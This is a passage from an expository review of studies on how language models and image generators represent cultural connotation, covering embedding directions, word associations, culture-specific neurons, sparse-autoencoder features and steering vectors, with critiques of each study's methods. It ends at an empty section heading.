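Before a language model processes a sentence, it replaces each word or piece of a word with a fixed list of numbers from a table, called the embedding matrix. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's factors in that table. For each scale they took ten pairs of antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel", and subtracted one vector from the other. They scaled each difference to a length of 1 and averaged the results:

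d = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ⱼ − a⁻ⱼ) / ‖a⁺ⱼ − a⁻ⱼ‖

Here a⁺ⱼ and a⁻ⱼ are the vectors of the two words in pair j, N is the number of pairs, and d is the direction of the scale. A word's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

Suppose, as an invented example, that each word is a vector of two numbers, with "kind" at (4, 1) and "cruel" at (1, 5). Their difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, −0.8). If "gentle" is (5, 2) and "brutal" is (1, 5), their difference is (4, −3), which scales to (0.8, −0.6) in the same way. The average of the two scaled differences, (0.7, −0.7), is the kind–cruel direction. The cosine similarity with this direction is 0.71 for "puppy" at (4, 0) and −0.14 for "cur" at (3, 4), so "puppy" is closer to the "kind" end.

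The real table has more than a thousand numbers per word. Kozlowski and colleagues scored 301 words on 28 scales in three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, and compared the scores with ratings by 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations were moderate, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale, and the patterns in Llama and Qwen models were similar but somewhat weaker. However, the method doesn't use the ratings to find the directions, so it avoids the risk that a trained probe has memorised which words people like.

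The scales also overlapped in the models much as they did in the survey. Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. The main component was evaluation. Another was roughly activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. The remaining component, which Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", ran from "plain" and "base" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming", and appeared in place of potency. So the models' vocabulary reproduces the distinction between good and bad well, but the one between strong and weak less clearly.

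To find out whether the models use these directions, the researchers moved a word's vector along one scale by 35% of the vector's length and asked the model about another scale. For example, they pushed "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel". The more closely two scales were aligned, the more a push along one changed the answers about the other. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the average change was about 10 percentage points. The invented vectors show why. If soft–hard is the direction (1, 0), pushing "cur" along it by 35% of its length gives (4.75, 4), which also raises its kindness score from −0.14 to 0.09.

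Affective meaning therefore meets the *used* condition, at least when the task is a questionnaire. Whether it meets the *separable* condition is less certain. Kozlowski and colleagues say their preliminary tests indicated that a push of this size left a word's definition intact, but their main measurements are of feelings. These show how changing one feeling associated with a word changes others, not whether the feelings can change without changing what the word refers to. The embedding matrix can't meet the *culturally specific* condition because it has only one entry for "white", whether the word describes a wedding in Leeds or a funeral in Xi'an. Any adjustment for audience or setting has to happen in later layers, which this study didn't examine.

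### Comparing Polish, English and French

*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) compares affective directions between languages. It uses three existing sets of ratings, covering 4,905 Polish words, 13,915 English words and 1,031 French words. Words are rated for *valence*, *arousal* and *dominance*, which roughly match Osgood's evaluation, activity and potency. The French set has no dominance ratings.

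They used the ratings themselves, rather than antonyms, to find the direction that best predicts how people scored each word. Their word embeddings came from a collection in which other researchers had rotated the three languages into a common space so that translations lie near each other. In that space, predicted and actual valence correlated at 0.74 for Polish and 0.73 for English. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.55 for arousal, and 0.64 and 0.65 for dominance. The printed French correlations match the English ones to the third decimal place, probably because of a copying error, but the French directions accounted for 59% of the variation in valence and 52% in arousal. Researchers can therefore estimate all three kinds of feeling from patterns of word use, wherever there are ratings to check against.

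The researchers then measured the cosine between the directions for each pair of languages. The table gives 95% intervals.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared, while arousal and dominance differ more. The figures support this for English and Polish, but not for Polish and French, where valence is no more shared than arousal. The French word list is also by far the shortest, and a direction fitted to fewer words is noisier, which alone makes it look less like the others.

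Even a cosine of 0.88 leaves room for disagreement, since two vectors of length 1 with that cosine differ by a vector about 0.49 long. Sikora and colleagues looked at which words lie along that difference. For arousal, the Polish side had words for killing and illness, while the English side had words for sightseeing and bright colours. For dominance, the Polish side had words for monarchs, warlords and demons, while the English side had words for kitchens, toilets, apologies and reports.

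Some of the clusters in these lists plainly reflect the source texts rather than national character. One consists of place names around Kraków and Tarnów, and another of surnames from Quebec. An English cluster for valence contains "unblock" and "indeffed" (Wikipedia editors' slang for banned indefinitely) because the embeddings learned from text that discusses such bans. The rating lists also contain different words, so a gap between two directions can come from the choice of words. Sikora and colleagues rightly treat the clusters as hypotheses for later tests with matched words and bilingual raters.

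A model can also rate the feeling of a text directly. In *REGARD* (2026), two language models rated valence, arousal and dominance in Russian-language texts, and people rated 300 of the same texts. The largest disagreements are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the models were wrong. In the two described here, the models' ratings fit the surface of the text. For a text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, the models gave a valence of 0.90 and people gave 0.43. According to *REGARD*, the text was diplomatic and people noticed the ambivalence behind it. For a text about elections in Tajikistan in 1992, the models rated dominance at 0.10, interpreting the text as about a crisis, while people rated it at 0.80, interpreting it as about power.

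### Word associations

In a word association test, people see a cue word and give the first word that comes to mind. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China, using 881 cues that all four groups had answered. The data came from the Small World of Words, an online project in which each participant gives up to three responses per cue.

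They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "When 'red' is mentioned, people often think of the following words:", and ranked possible responses by the probability that the model gave them. Their measure, PWR@K, is the share of people's responses that appear among the model's top K, with extra weight for common ones:

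PWR@K = Σᵢ (1/i) · [aᵢ is in the top K] / Σᵢ (1/i)

Here aᵢ is the group's i-th most common response, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a group's responses to "red" were "blood", "colour" and "anger", in that order, and the model listed "blood" and "anger" but not "colour", the score would be (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 73%.

Both models matched Americans best, followed by Britons, Oceanians and Chinese participants. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards American culture. But the groups differ greatly in size, averaging about 59 American participants per cue, 37 Chinese, 9 British and 8 from Oceania. With nine people, a list of 14 responses is bound to include many that only one person gave, and no model could be expected to predict those. The gap between Americans and Britons may therefore partly reflect the small British sample.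 Sample size explains less of the Chinese result, because there were four times as many Chinese participants as British ones and the models still matched them less well.

Dai and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with a method they call CultureSteer. They trained each model on people's actual responses and added a small adjustment for each culture:

h̃ = h + ε · hW_c

In this formula, h is the model's hidden state, W_c is a matrix learned for culture c, and ε is 0.001. The method greatly improved the scores. The researchers also trained a version without W_c, and comparing the two shows how much of the improvement came from W_c. The table gives PWR@10 as a percentage on cues held out of training.

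| People | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained without W_c | Llama, trained with W_c | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained without W_c | Qwen, trained with W_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.3 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 26.2 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| United Kingdom | 25.0 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 22.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Oceania | 23.3 | 45.1 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| China | 18.4 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 17.2 | 33.5 | 44.9 |

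Most of the gain came from learning how people do word association in general. Llama improved by 38 points on American responses, 35 of them without the culture-specific component, W_c. The exception is Qwen with Chinese responses, where W_c added about 11 of the 28 points. But only the Chinese cues and responses were in Chinese, and the rest were in English, so W_c may have captured features of the Chinese language as well as Chinese associations. When Dai and colleagues translated the Chinese material into English, the untrained models' scores fell further, from 18.4 to 15.6 for Llama and from 17.2 to 10.3 for Qwen. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese prompts were lowering the models' scores, although dictionary translations of one-word responses are also a poor record of what people in China had in mind.

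The trained models also did better on two other tests, one drawn from a survey of values and one about everyday life in different countries. They scored two to six points higher than the untrained models in 13 of 14 comparisons. This suggests that word associations carry information that is useful for other tasks. Because the comparison was with untrained models, it can't show how much the culture-specific part contributed.

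Two societies can also differ in their word associations without differing in what a thing means to them. In Dai and colleagues' main example, Britons connect "red" with "see red" (to be angry), while Australians mention "red tape" (bureaucracy). But Britons complain about red tape too, and there were so few respondents that one or two could have produced the contrast. More importantly, someone who answers "tape" has completed a familiar phrase, and may not think of bureaucracy when she sees a red dress. Anger is more plausibly part of the colour's connotation, but a test that scores both answers the same way can't distinguish a connotation from a familiar phrase.

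### One answer where people give forty

Groups have characteristic word associations, but their members don't all share them. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, tested whether models reproduce that variety. They gave three models 490 English cues 100 times each and compared the results with those of 100 people. On average, people gave 38.4 different first responses per cue, compared with 14.5 for Mistral-7B, 6.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand" and the rest gave 29 other answers, while Qwen said "sand" every time.

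Those figures are for the default *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable words. At twice that temperature, Mistral's variety rose to 33.8 responses, close to the human figure, but its answers became much less typical of people's. Its score on a measure of this fell from 1.50 to 0.63, compared with an average of 1.67 for the people. Qwen barely changed, and Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single prototypical person.

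When two groups share the same most common association, a model that gives only that answer loses the connotations that distinguish them. For example, people in Brisbane and Boston might both answer "sand" most often when given "beach", but differ in their other answers. However, the experiment measured the models' answers, not what they represent internally. Qwen may well represent "sunburn" as related to "beach" and produce it when the conversation turns to skin. All the cues were in English and the study didn't compare cultures, so it shows a loss of variety but not whose associations are missing.

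### Colours and words in Japan

An earlier comparison shows that a model can capture the structure of people's associations and still miss their content. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) used a survey of 12,369 people in Japan. Participants saw 17 colours and chose a matching word from ten options in each of eight categories, such as tastes, landscapes and emotions. The researchers put the same questions in Japanese to OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, giving the colours as images or numerical codes.

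The best model, GPT-4o with images, had a median accuracy of about 50% at picking the word participants chose most often, compared with 10% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones, and GPT-4o is now old, so current models may do better still. GPT-4o matched red with "spicy", as participants did, whereas GPT-3 chose "sweet". But the models rarely called burgundy, violet and several other colours "old-fashioned", as participants did. Participants also linked blue most strongly with "sad", and no model did.

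Western training data does not easily explain the last case. English speakers who are sad say they feel blue, so a model that had only learned American associations should have got the Japanese answer right. Fukushima and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble with abstract or subjective words. That is a different problem from cultural bias, and more text from Japan might not fix it.

They also measured how differently people treated each pair of colours across all 80 words and did the same for the models. For every model except GPT-3, the two sets of differences correlated at around 0.7. So the models matched people fairly well on which colours go together, but often chose different words for them. The correlation is therefore little help to a designer who needs a colour that looks old-fashioned to Japanese customers.

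### Metaphors for five countries

In longer texts, it is harder to tell whether a difference in wording is a difference in meaning. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in a particular culture. They tested five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil), plus a prompt that named no country. They told the model to avoid tourist clichés and collected 20 answers for each combination, all in English.

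Seventeen of the 20 answers for death in India used the same image, a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most answers for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, which comes from an old idiom.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the model often acts as a translator, putting a dominant way of thinking into local terms. The clay pot is poor evidence for that, because it differs from the American answer in meaning as well as wording. It expresses a definite view of death, in which nothing is lost because the air was never really separate from the sky. The problem is that the model uses one philosophical school to represent over a billion people, many of whom are Muslim or Christian or have never heard of the pot. The Chinese leaf is an authentic image, but in ordinary use the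 idiom is mostly about people who return to their native place in old age, so its usual associations are with home more than with dying.

The evidence for a Western default is also mixed. Chang and colleagues turned the answers into vectors and tested whether answers to the prompt that named no country were closer to the American answers than to those for each other country. They were closer to the American answers in six of 20 comparisons, three of which were for death, and closer to another country's in two (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom). The other 12 showed no significant difference. These distances reflect vocabulary as well as ideas. Answers for India mention stepwells and hand-loomed textiles, while answers with no country named seldom use any culture's symbols, so they could be closer to the American answers just because both lack such words. The study had no human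 judges, who might have been able to distinguish differences in ideas from differences in vocabulary.

### Stories from matched proverbs

In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) collected 414 proverbs, with versions across 15 languages that are supposed to share the same meaning. They had four open models write about 13,000 short stories based on either the original proverb, in English or Arabic, or a counterpart in another language. They then compared the stories by turning them into vectors.

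Stories written from a proverb and from its translation were usually similar, as were stories by different models, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.88. The characters and events changed more. A model given "More haste, less speed" wrote about somebody who rushes to a job interview and fails, but the translated proverb led to a story about a café worker who succeeds by keeping calm. For an Arabic proverb about dogs that bark while the caravan moves on, the story was about a desert journey in the original language and a struggling romance writer in German. Alshaalan and colleagues conclude that models keep the lesson but change who acts and who has power, so similarity scores can overstate how much of a culture survives.

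The warning about similarity measures is sound, but the evidence that language causes the rearrangement is weaker than it looks. Who acts changed in 96% of pairs and who has power changed in 69%, but these figures come from 500 pairs that the researchers had ranked highly partly because they showed such changes, so they aren't rates for the whole collection. A model asked twice for a story about haste also tends to invent two different people, even in the same language. In the full data, characters who act had about the same power score in both conditions, while characters who are acted upon scored significantly lower in the translated one. That score measures whether a character's name or description is closer to words such as "leader" than to words such as "victim", and nobody from the cultures concerned judged whether the stories seemed authentic.

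A deeper difficulty is that proverbs with similar lessons can have different connotations, as in the example Alshaalan and colleagues use to explain their project. They pair an Arabic proverb, which says that whoever does not know a falcon will roast it, with the English "You never miss the water till the well runs dry". Both are about failing to value something. But the person with the dry well learns what he has lost, while the person who roasts the falcon may never find out. The falcon also connotes prestige and rank, which water does not. A model that reduces both proverbs to "appreciate what you have" loses the snobbery of the Arabic one, and a measure that checks only for the lesson would still give the model a perfect score.

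### The shared part and the remainder

What these studies measure best is the part of connotation that societies have in common. Write the feeling or association that a word w has in culture c as

x(w, c) = s(w) + r(w, c)

where s(w) is the average across cultures and r(w, c) is how far culture c departs from it. A model that knew only s would do well on most of these tests, because s is usually the larger part. When researchers asked 4,598 people in 30 nations to match 12 colour terms with 20 emotions, the average similarity of the patterns was 0.88, although nationality still predicted part of the answers. A model that gave every nation the same worldwide answer could score very well on such data while knowing nothing of r.

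The errors in r matter more than their size suggests for a model that has to act appropriately. People rarely need help recognising that "murder" has bad connotations and "puppy" has good ones, and nobody takes offence when a model agrees. They need help with the few words, colours and gifts whose connotations in another society differ from those in their own.

Subtracting one culture from another removes the shared part:

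x(w, China) − x(w, UK) = r(w, China) − r(w, UK)

A direct test would therefore compare how a model differs between two audiences with how the people in those audiences differ, using enough people in each group to distinguish a shared custom from one person's unusual answer. Kozlowski and colleagues couldn't do this because their raters all came from one country, and Sikora and colleagues compared whole directions fitted to different lists of words. Dai and colleagues came closest by training models with and without a culture-specific part, but that part made a large difference only for Qwen and China, where the language had changed along with the audience.

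## Where cultural knowledge sits inside the models

Researchers have started to search the layers beyond the embedding matrix for the parts that matter to cultural questions. Switching off or amplifying the parts they have found changes what the models produce. But these parts mostly hold knowledge of what people in a country eat, wear and do, and a model can have that knowledge without representing what those things mean to people.

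Researchers have mostly searched for neurons that hold cultural knowledge. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes one word at a time and plays a large part in recalling facts. Each *neuron* in the MLP has an activation, a number that multiplies a fixed list of numbers before the layer adds the result to the hidden state.

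### Finding neurons by their effect on the answer

The direct way to test a neuron is to set it to zero and check whether the model still answers correctly. Models have millions of neurons, so doing this one at a time is impractical. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, use a shortcut in a method they call CULNIG. If n is the neuron's activation and P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the neuron's score is

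s = n × ∂P/∂n

The second factor, the gradient, is how fast P changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation estimates what would happen if the neuron were gone. For a small change, P follows roughly a straight line, so its value at some other activation u is

P(u) ≈ P(n) + (u − n) × ∂P/∂n

Setting u to zero and rearranging gives P(n) − P(0) ≈ n × ∂P/∂n, which is the score. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2, the gradient is 0.05 and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70. The score is 0.10, so removing the neuron should lower the probability to about 0.60. The estimate can be wrong if the graph of probability against activation curves a lot between 2 and 0, but a single run of the model gives estimates for every neuron.

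Yamamoto and colleagues computed the scores on BLEnD, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They used the questions on food, work life and sport to find neurons, and kept those on education, family and holidays for testing.

Some neurons score highly only because they help with any multiple-choice question. To discount them, the researchers reran the items with only the instructions and answer options, and subtracted each neuron's score on these from its original score. Other neurons react to the name of a country, which appears in every BLEnD question. The researchers therefore wrote reading exercises in which the answer is always a country named in the passage. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one company and spends the summer there. The model has to say where he went, and knowing about either country doesn't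 help.

They took the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons by the score left after the subtraction. They then removed any that were also in the top 1% on the reading exercises, and called the rest "culture-general". To find neurons specific to one country, they repeated the procedure with that country's questions and kept only neurons that scored at least half a standard deviation above their own average across the 16 countries.

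In all six models tested, the culture-general neurons made up less than 1% of all neurons and were mostly in the MLPs of the shallow to middle layers. Switching them off lowered scores on the held-out BLEnD topics by as much as 30 percentage points, from 66.0% to 35.8% in Qwen3-14B. Guessing would score 25%, so that model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. For two other models, the table compares switching off these neurons with switching off the same number of random ones.

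| Test | Guessing | Gemma 3 12B | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off | Llama-3.1-8B | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, held-out topics | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| CulturalBench (cultural facts) | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| NormAd (etiquette) | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
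| WorldValuesBench (survey answers) | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 50.0 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 55.8 |

The damage is mostly confined to culture in Gemma but not in Llama, which lost 25 points on common sense and fell to chance level on QNLI, where the answer is in the text provided. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that the common-sense test includes some cultural questions, such as which island country is fond of ferrets, but it would take a great many of these to account for a 25-point drop.

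NormAd and WorldValuesBench come closest to testing connotation. NormAd tests whether a model can judge if the behaviour in a described scene is acceptable in a given country, and WorldValuesBench tests whether it can predict how people there answered a survey about values. When the neurons selected on food, work and sport were switched off, Gemma lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on the held-out BLEnD topics, but only a quarter on NormAd and two fifths on WorldValuesBench. In phi-4 and Falcon3, the WorldValuesBench score rose slightly. These neurons therefore do contribute to answers about manners and values, but less, and less reliably, than to answers on the held-out BLEnD topics.

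Yamamoto and colleagues found that none of these neurons works as a switch for "this is a cultural matter" or "this is Iran". Gemma's top culture-general neuron had a positive score on 29% of the questions, scattered across topics and countries. The top neuron for Iran had a positive score on 38% of the Iranian questions, and also scored highly on questions about Azerbaijan. The researchers conclude that the neurons hold pieces of knowledge. Related countries seem to share some of these pieces, since switching off the neurons for Mexico did the most harm to answers about Mexico and, on average, the next most to answers about Spain. The link between a country's neurons and questions about that country was less clear for etiquette.

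### Separating culture from language

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, started from a different worry. A neuron that responds to Persian proverbs may be responding to Persian. They measured how often each neuron is active (above zero) in texts from six cultures, and turned the six frequencies into shares p that add up to 1. A neuron's entropy is then

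H = −Σ p log p

and it is low when one culture accounts for most of the neuron's activity. A neuron that is equally active in all six has an entropy of 1.79, the maximum. One that is active on 50% of the words in Persian texts and 2% in each of the other five has an entropy of 0.72. Namazifard and Galke took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons. They repeated the calculation on Wikipedia articles in each language to find language neurons, and removed those from the culture set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons survived.

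Their texts include proverbs, idioms, irony and poetry, so they contain far more connotation than BLEnD does. However, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. Switching off one culture's neurons raised perplexity on that culture's texts and hardly changed it on other cultures' texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that weren't also language neurons accounted for about 76% of the effect.

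Namazifard and Galke found the neurons mainly in the upper layers, close to the output, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the shallow to middle layers. The two groups also disagree about whether cultures share neurons. Namazifard and Galke found none common to all six cultures.

The second disagreement comes largely from the methods. A search for low-entropy neurons excludes any neuron that is equally active for every culture, because such a neuron has the highest possible entropy. CULNIG, by contrast, pools the questions from all 16 countries and selects for neurons that help across them.

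The first is harder to settle. Yamamoto and colleagues tried the entropy method on Gemma 3 12B and could not reproduce its results. Switching off the neurons it selected had a negligible effect on the model's performance in their tests. They suggest that these neurons respond to word patterns typical of a culture's texts. That would fit the perplexity results, because a model can get worse at predicting the exact wording of a Danish text without losing any knowledge of Denmark. Genre may also play a part, since subtracting neurons that respond to Danish encyclopedia articles could leave some that respond to Danish slang or survey statements.

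The location of cultural knowledge still varies between models when every question is in the same language. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) asked three vision-language models questions in English about photographs from 25 cultural groups. They scored each neuron by how much more often it was active for its top culture than for the second-highest. Switching off the 1% of neurons with the largest differences harmed answers about the matching culture more than answers about other cultures. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified a photograph of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery, until the researchers switched the neurons off. These neurons were concentrated in the middle to late layers, although the pattern varied between models.

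Both methods that count how often a neuron is active therefore point to later layers than the method that estimates a neuron's effect on the answer. The reported location of "cultural knowledge" may depend partly on the method used, but nobody has yet tested this by running all three on the same model with the same questions.

### Answers with and without a stated country

Sometimes a model gives the right answer for a country only when the prompt names that country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

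To measure this gap, they wrote questions about likely names, cities and customs, each with one American answer and one local answer, and added questions from CulturalBench. For example, they compared a model's score in English after "I live in Turkey" with its score in Turkish with no country mentioned, and did the same for Russian, French and Bengali. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya-8b in Bengali. It was 35 for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B.

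The model's weaker Bengali could explain part of the gap, since the language changes along with the country, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. In a further test, adding a single local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly narrowed the gap.

When no country was given, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. That seems sensible, since a question about likely names can't be answered without knowing the country, and the language doesn't always identify it. French, for example, is spoken in Dakar as well as Paris. The models also don't simply default to American answers. When Gemma 2 9B got the questions in English with no country, it chose the American answer only 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance with two options. When the prompt mentioned the United States, it did so 90% of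 the time.

Naming the country also made the models' writing less varied and, according to a language model used as a judge, more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues found this by comparing 30 model-written versions of each of 24 short pieces.

The researchers then looked for the layers where the answer becomes specific to a country. They copied the hidden state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, one layer at a time, and checked when the answer changed to the local one. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, this happened between about layers 23 and 30, whether the prompt stated a country or only its language served as the cue. Finding these layers is different from finding a neuron that helps a model recall a Turkish dish. A model could recall facts in its early layers and select the country in later ones, which would explain some of the disagreement between studies about location,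 but nobody has shown that this happens.

Next they tried to get the benefit of naming a country without naming it. They averaged the hidden states for prompts with the country, subtracted the average for prompts without it, and added the difference to the hidden state while the model wrote:

v = mean(h with country) − mean(h without country)

h̃ = h + αv

Here α sets the steering strength. A vector built only from questions about names also worked on questions about cities, raising the share of local answers from 43% to 67%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country. So the vector carries something more general than a list of Turkish names. Steering helped much less on CulturalBench, whose questions come from earlier work. It raised the score from 75% to between 77% and 78%, while naming the country raised it to 86%.

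A vector averaged from the other countries also increased local answers for a country left out of the average. For Russia, they rose from 55% to 69%. The only alternative to the local answer in this test was American, so a vector that only steered the model away from American answers could have produced the same gain. Veselovsky and colleagues saw a similar improvement when each option came from a different culture, but they describe the evidence for a universal vector as preliminary.

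### Olive oil, tea and sanctions

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it stands for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to break a hidden state into more interpretable pieces. It rewrites the hidden state h as a sum

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. There may be 16,000 features or more, but training keeps nearly all the z's at zero for any given word. The hope is that the few that remain will each mean one thing.

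Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, applied this to 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly half collected from the web and half written by GPT-4.1. They first checked whether the country could be identified from the model's internal representations when its name was removed from the statements. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B did so with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels) of 53%, compared with 4.5% by chance. The score was above 30% at every layer, so information about the country is readable throughout the network. This is another reason not to expect it to be in one location.

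Khanuja and colleagues then selected the features whose strength gave the most information about the country. One, shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, responds to olives and olive oil. Another responds to tea and is present for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. India has a feature for its cuisine and institutions, and Japan has one for its government. Russia's most distinctive features concern sanctions and international relations. The researchers attribute this to how people write about Russia in the training text.

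The labels come from an automated service, and some of the matches are odd. In the early layers, one of Thailand's top features is labelled "African countries and geography", and one of Australia's has a label about India. None of the labels the researchers discuss concerns mourning, luck or offence, although they asked GPT-4.1 for facts of that kind. One of their examples was that buildings skip the number four because of its association with death. A feature for unlucky numbers may still exist among those they don't discuss.

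Khanuja and colleagues steered the model towards a country by taking the average strengths of the selected features for that country, subtracting the average for all the others, and converting the result back into a vector to add to the hidden state. They tested this on requests that mention no culture, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite, and had two language models judge the results. With Gemma 2 9B, the judges found steering alone more faithful to the culture than only naming the country in the prompt in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. They found its cultural details rarer in 53% and more common in 17%. Steering and naming the country together did better still. Steering towards Thailand worked best, with 19 wins and 3 losses for faithfulness, while steering towards Egypt lost more often than it won unless the prompt also named Egypt.

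However, the comparison is biased towards steering. For each country, the researchers chose the smallest steering strength that outscored the stated-country baseline, then compared steering with that same baseline. Because strong steering garbles the writing, they also set a minimum fluency score, but it was only 5 out of 10.

Their measure of American and British bias has a similar problem. With no country in the prompt, 60% of Gemma's responses were closest to the profile of the United States or the United Kingdom, and steering spread them much more evenly. But those profiles consist of the same features that the steering amplified. A story that mentions olive oil will count as Mediterranean even if a Greek reader would recognise nothing in it.

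The sample texts show what the judges rewarded. Asked to review an imaginary gadget for India, the unsteered model invented a chai-brewing machine when told the country. The steered model invented a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma and the promise of an awakening on the kitchen platform. Both scored 7 out of 10 for faithfulness, but the cooker scored much higher for rarity. For Egypt, the model wrote about a boy called Youssef with a kite from his grandfather when the prompt named the country. With steering added, it wrote about Ka-Ra, whose kite has hieroglyphs and an image of Horus. The judges preferred the steered version, although its details evoke ancient Egypt rather than the modern country.

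Veselovsky and colleagues reported the opposite, that steered stories were less stereotyped than those with a stated country. Both results may be right, since the two groups built their vectors differently. But both groups relied on a language model's judgement and did not ask people from the countries concerned.

### Image generators that need a push

The strongest claim that models hold cultural knowledge without using it concerns image generators. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied generators that accept prompts in many languages. Given "a traditional building" in Turkish or Portuguese, these models often draw one that could be anywhere or that looks English or American. Shi and colleagues argue that the models have the cultural knowledge but activate it too weakly.

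Researchers collected 7,932 photographs from 15 language regions and gave each two captions, one that only names the object and one that adds a cultural description, such as "Italian" before "architecture". They then fed the captions to two image generators and had vision-language models guess which region each generated image came from. The vision-language models guessed correctly for 21.7% of PEA-Diffusion's images with the plain caption and 35.6% with the cultural one. For AltDiffusion, the figures were 23.1% and 44.4%.

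Next they compared how PEA-Diffusion's text encoder, which processes the prompt, responded to the two kinds of caption. The difference was largest at layer 16. Using a sparse autoencoder at that layer, they found a few units for each culture that responded strongly to the cultural description and only weakly to the plain noun. When they switched these units off but left the description in the prompt, the score fell from 35.6% to 7.7%, about chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it only to 33.0%.

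In the opposite test, the researchers used plain captions and multiplied the activity of the culture's units by seven, leaving everything else unchanged. The score rose from 21.7% to 33.9%, almost as high as with the cultural description. They also kept a neutral English prompt and the random seed fixed while amplifying the units for China, Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine, one country at a time. The pictures took on visibly different styles.

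This is good evidence that the generators can draw more regional detail than they usually do, but weaker evidence that no knowledge is missing. Even with a cultural description in the prompt, more than half of the pictures weren't recognisable as coming from the right region. The judges are unlikely to have caused this, because in a separate test they matched real photographs to cultures 92% of the time. Some of the shortfall probably comes from things the generators can't draw.

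The score also doesn't test whether a picture's connotations are appropriate. Shi and colleagues start from the idea that language carries cultural connotations, but they measure whether a picture's region is recognisable. A picture of a birthday party where all the guests wear white mourning robes could get full marks as Chinese. This evidence is still better than the evidence for steered text, because experts screened the photographs for stereotypes and 50 specialists in cultural studies rated the method's pictures as more culturally relevant than other models' pictures. However, someone who asks in Turkish for a picture of a metal box may not want the box to look Turkish.

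### Connotation or cultural fact?

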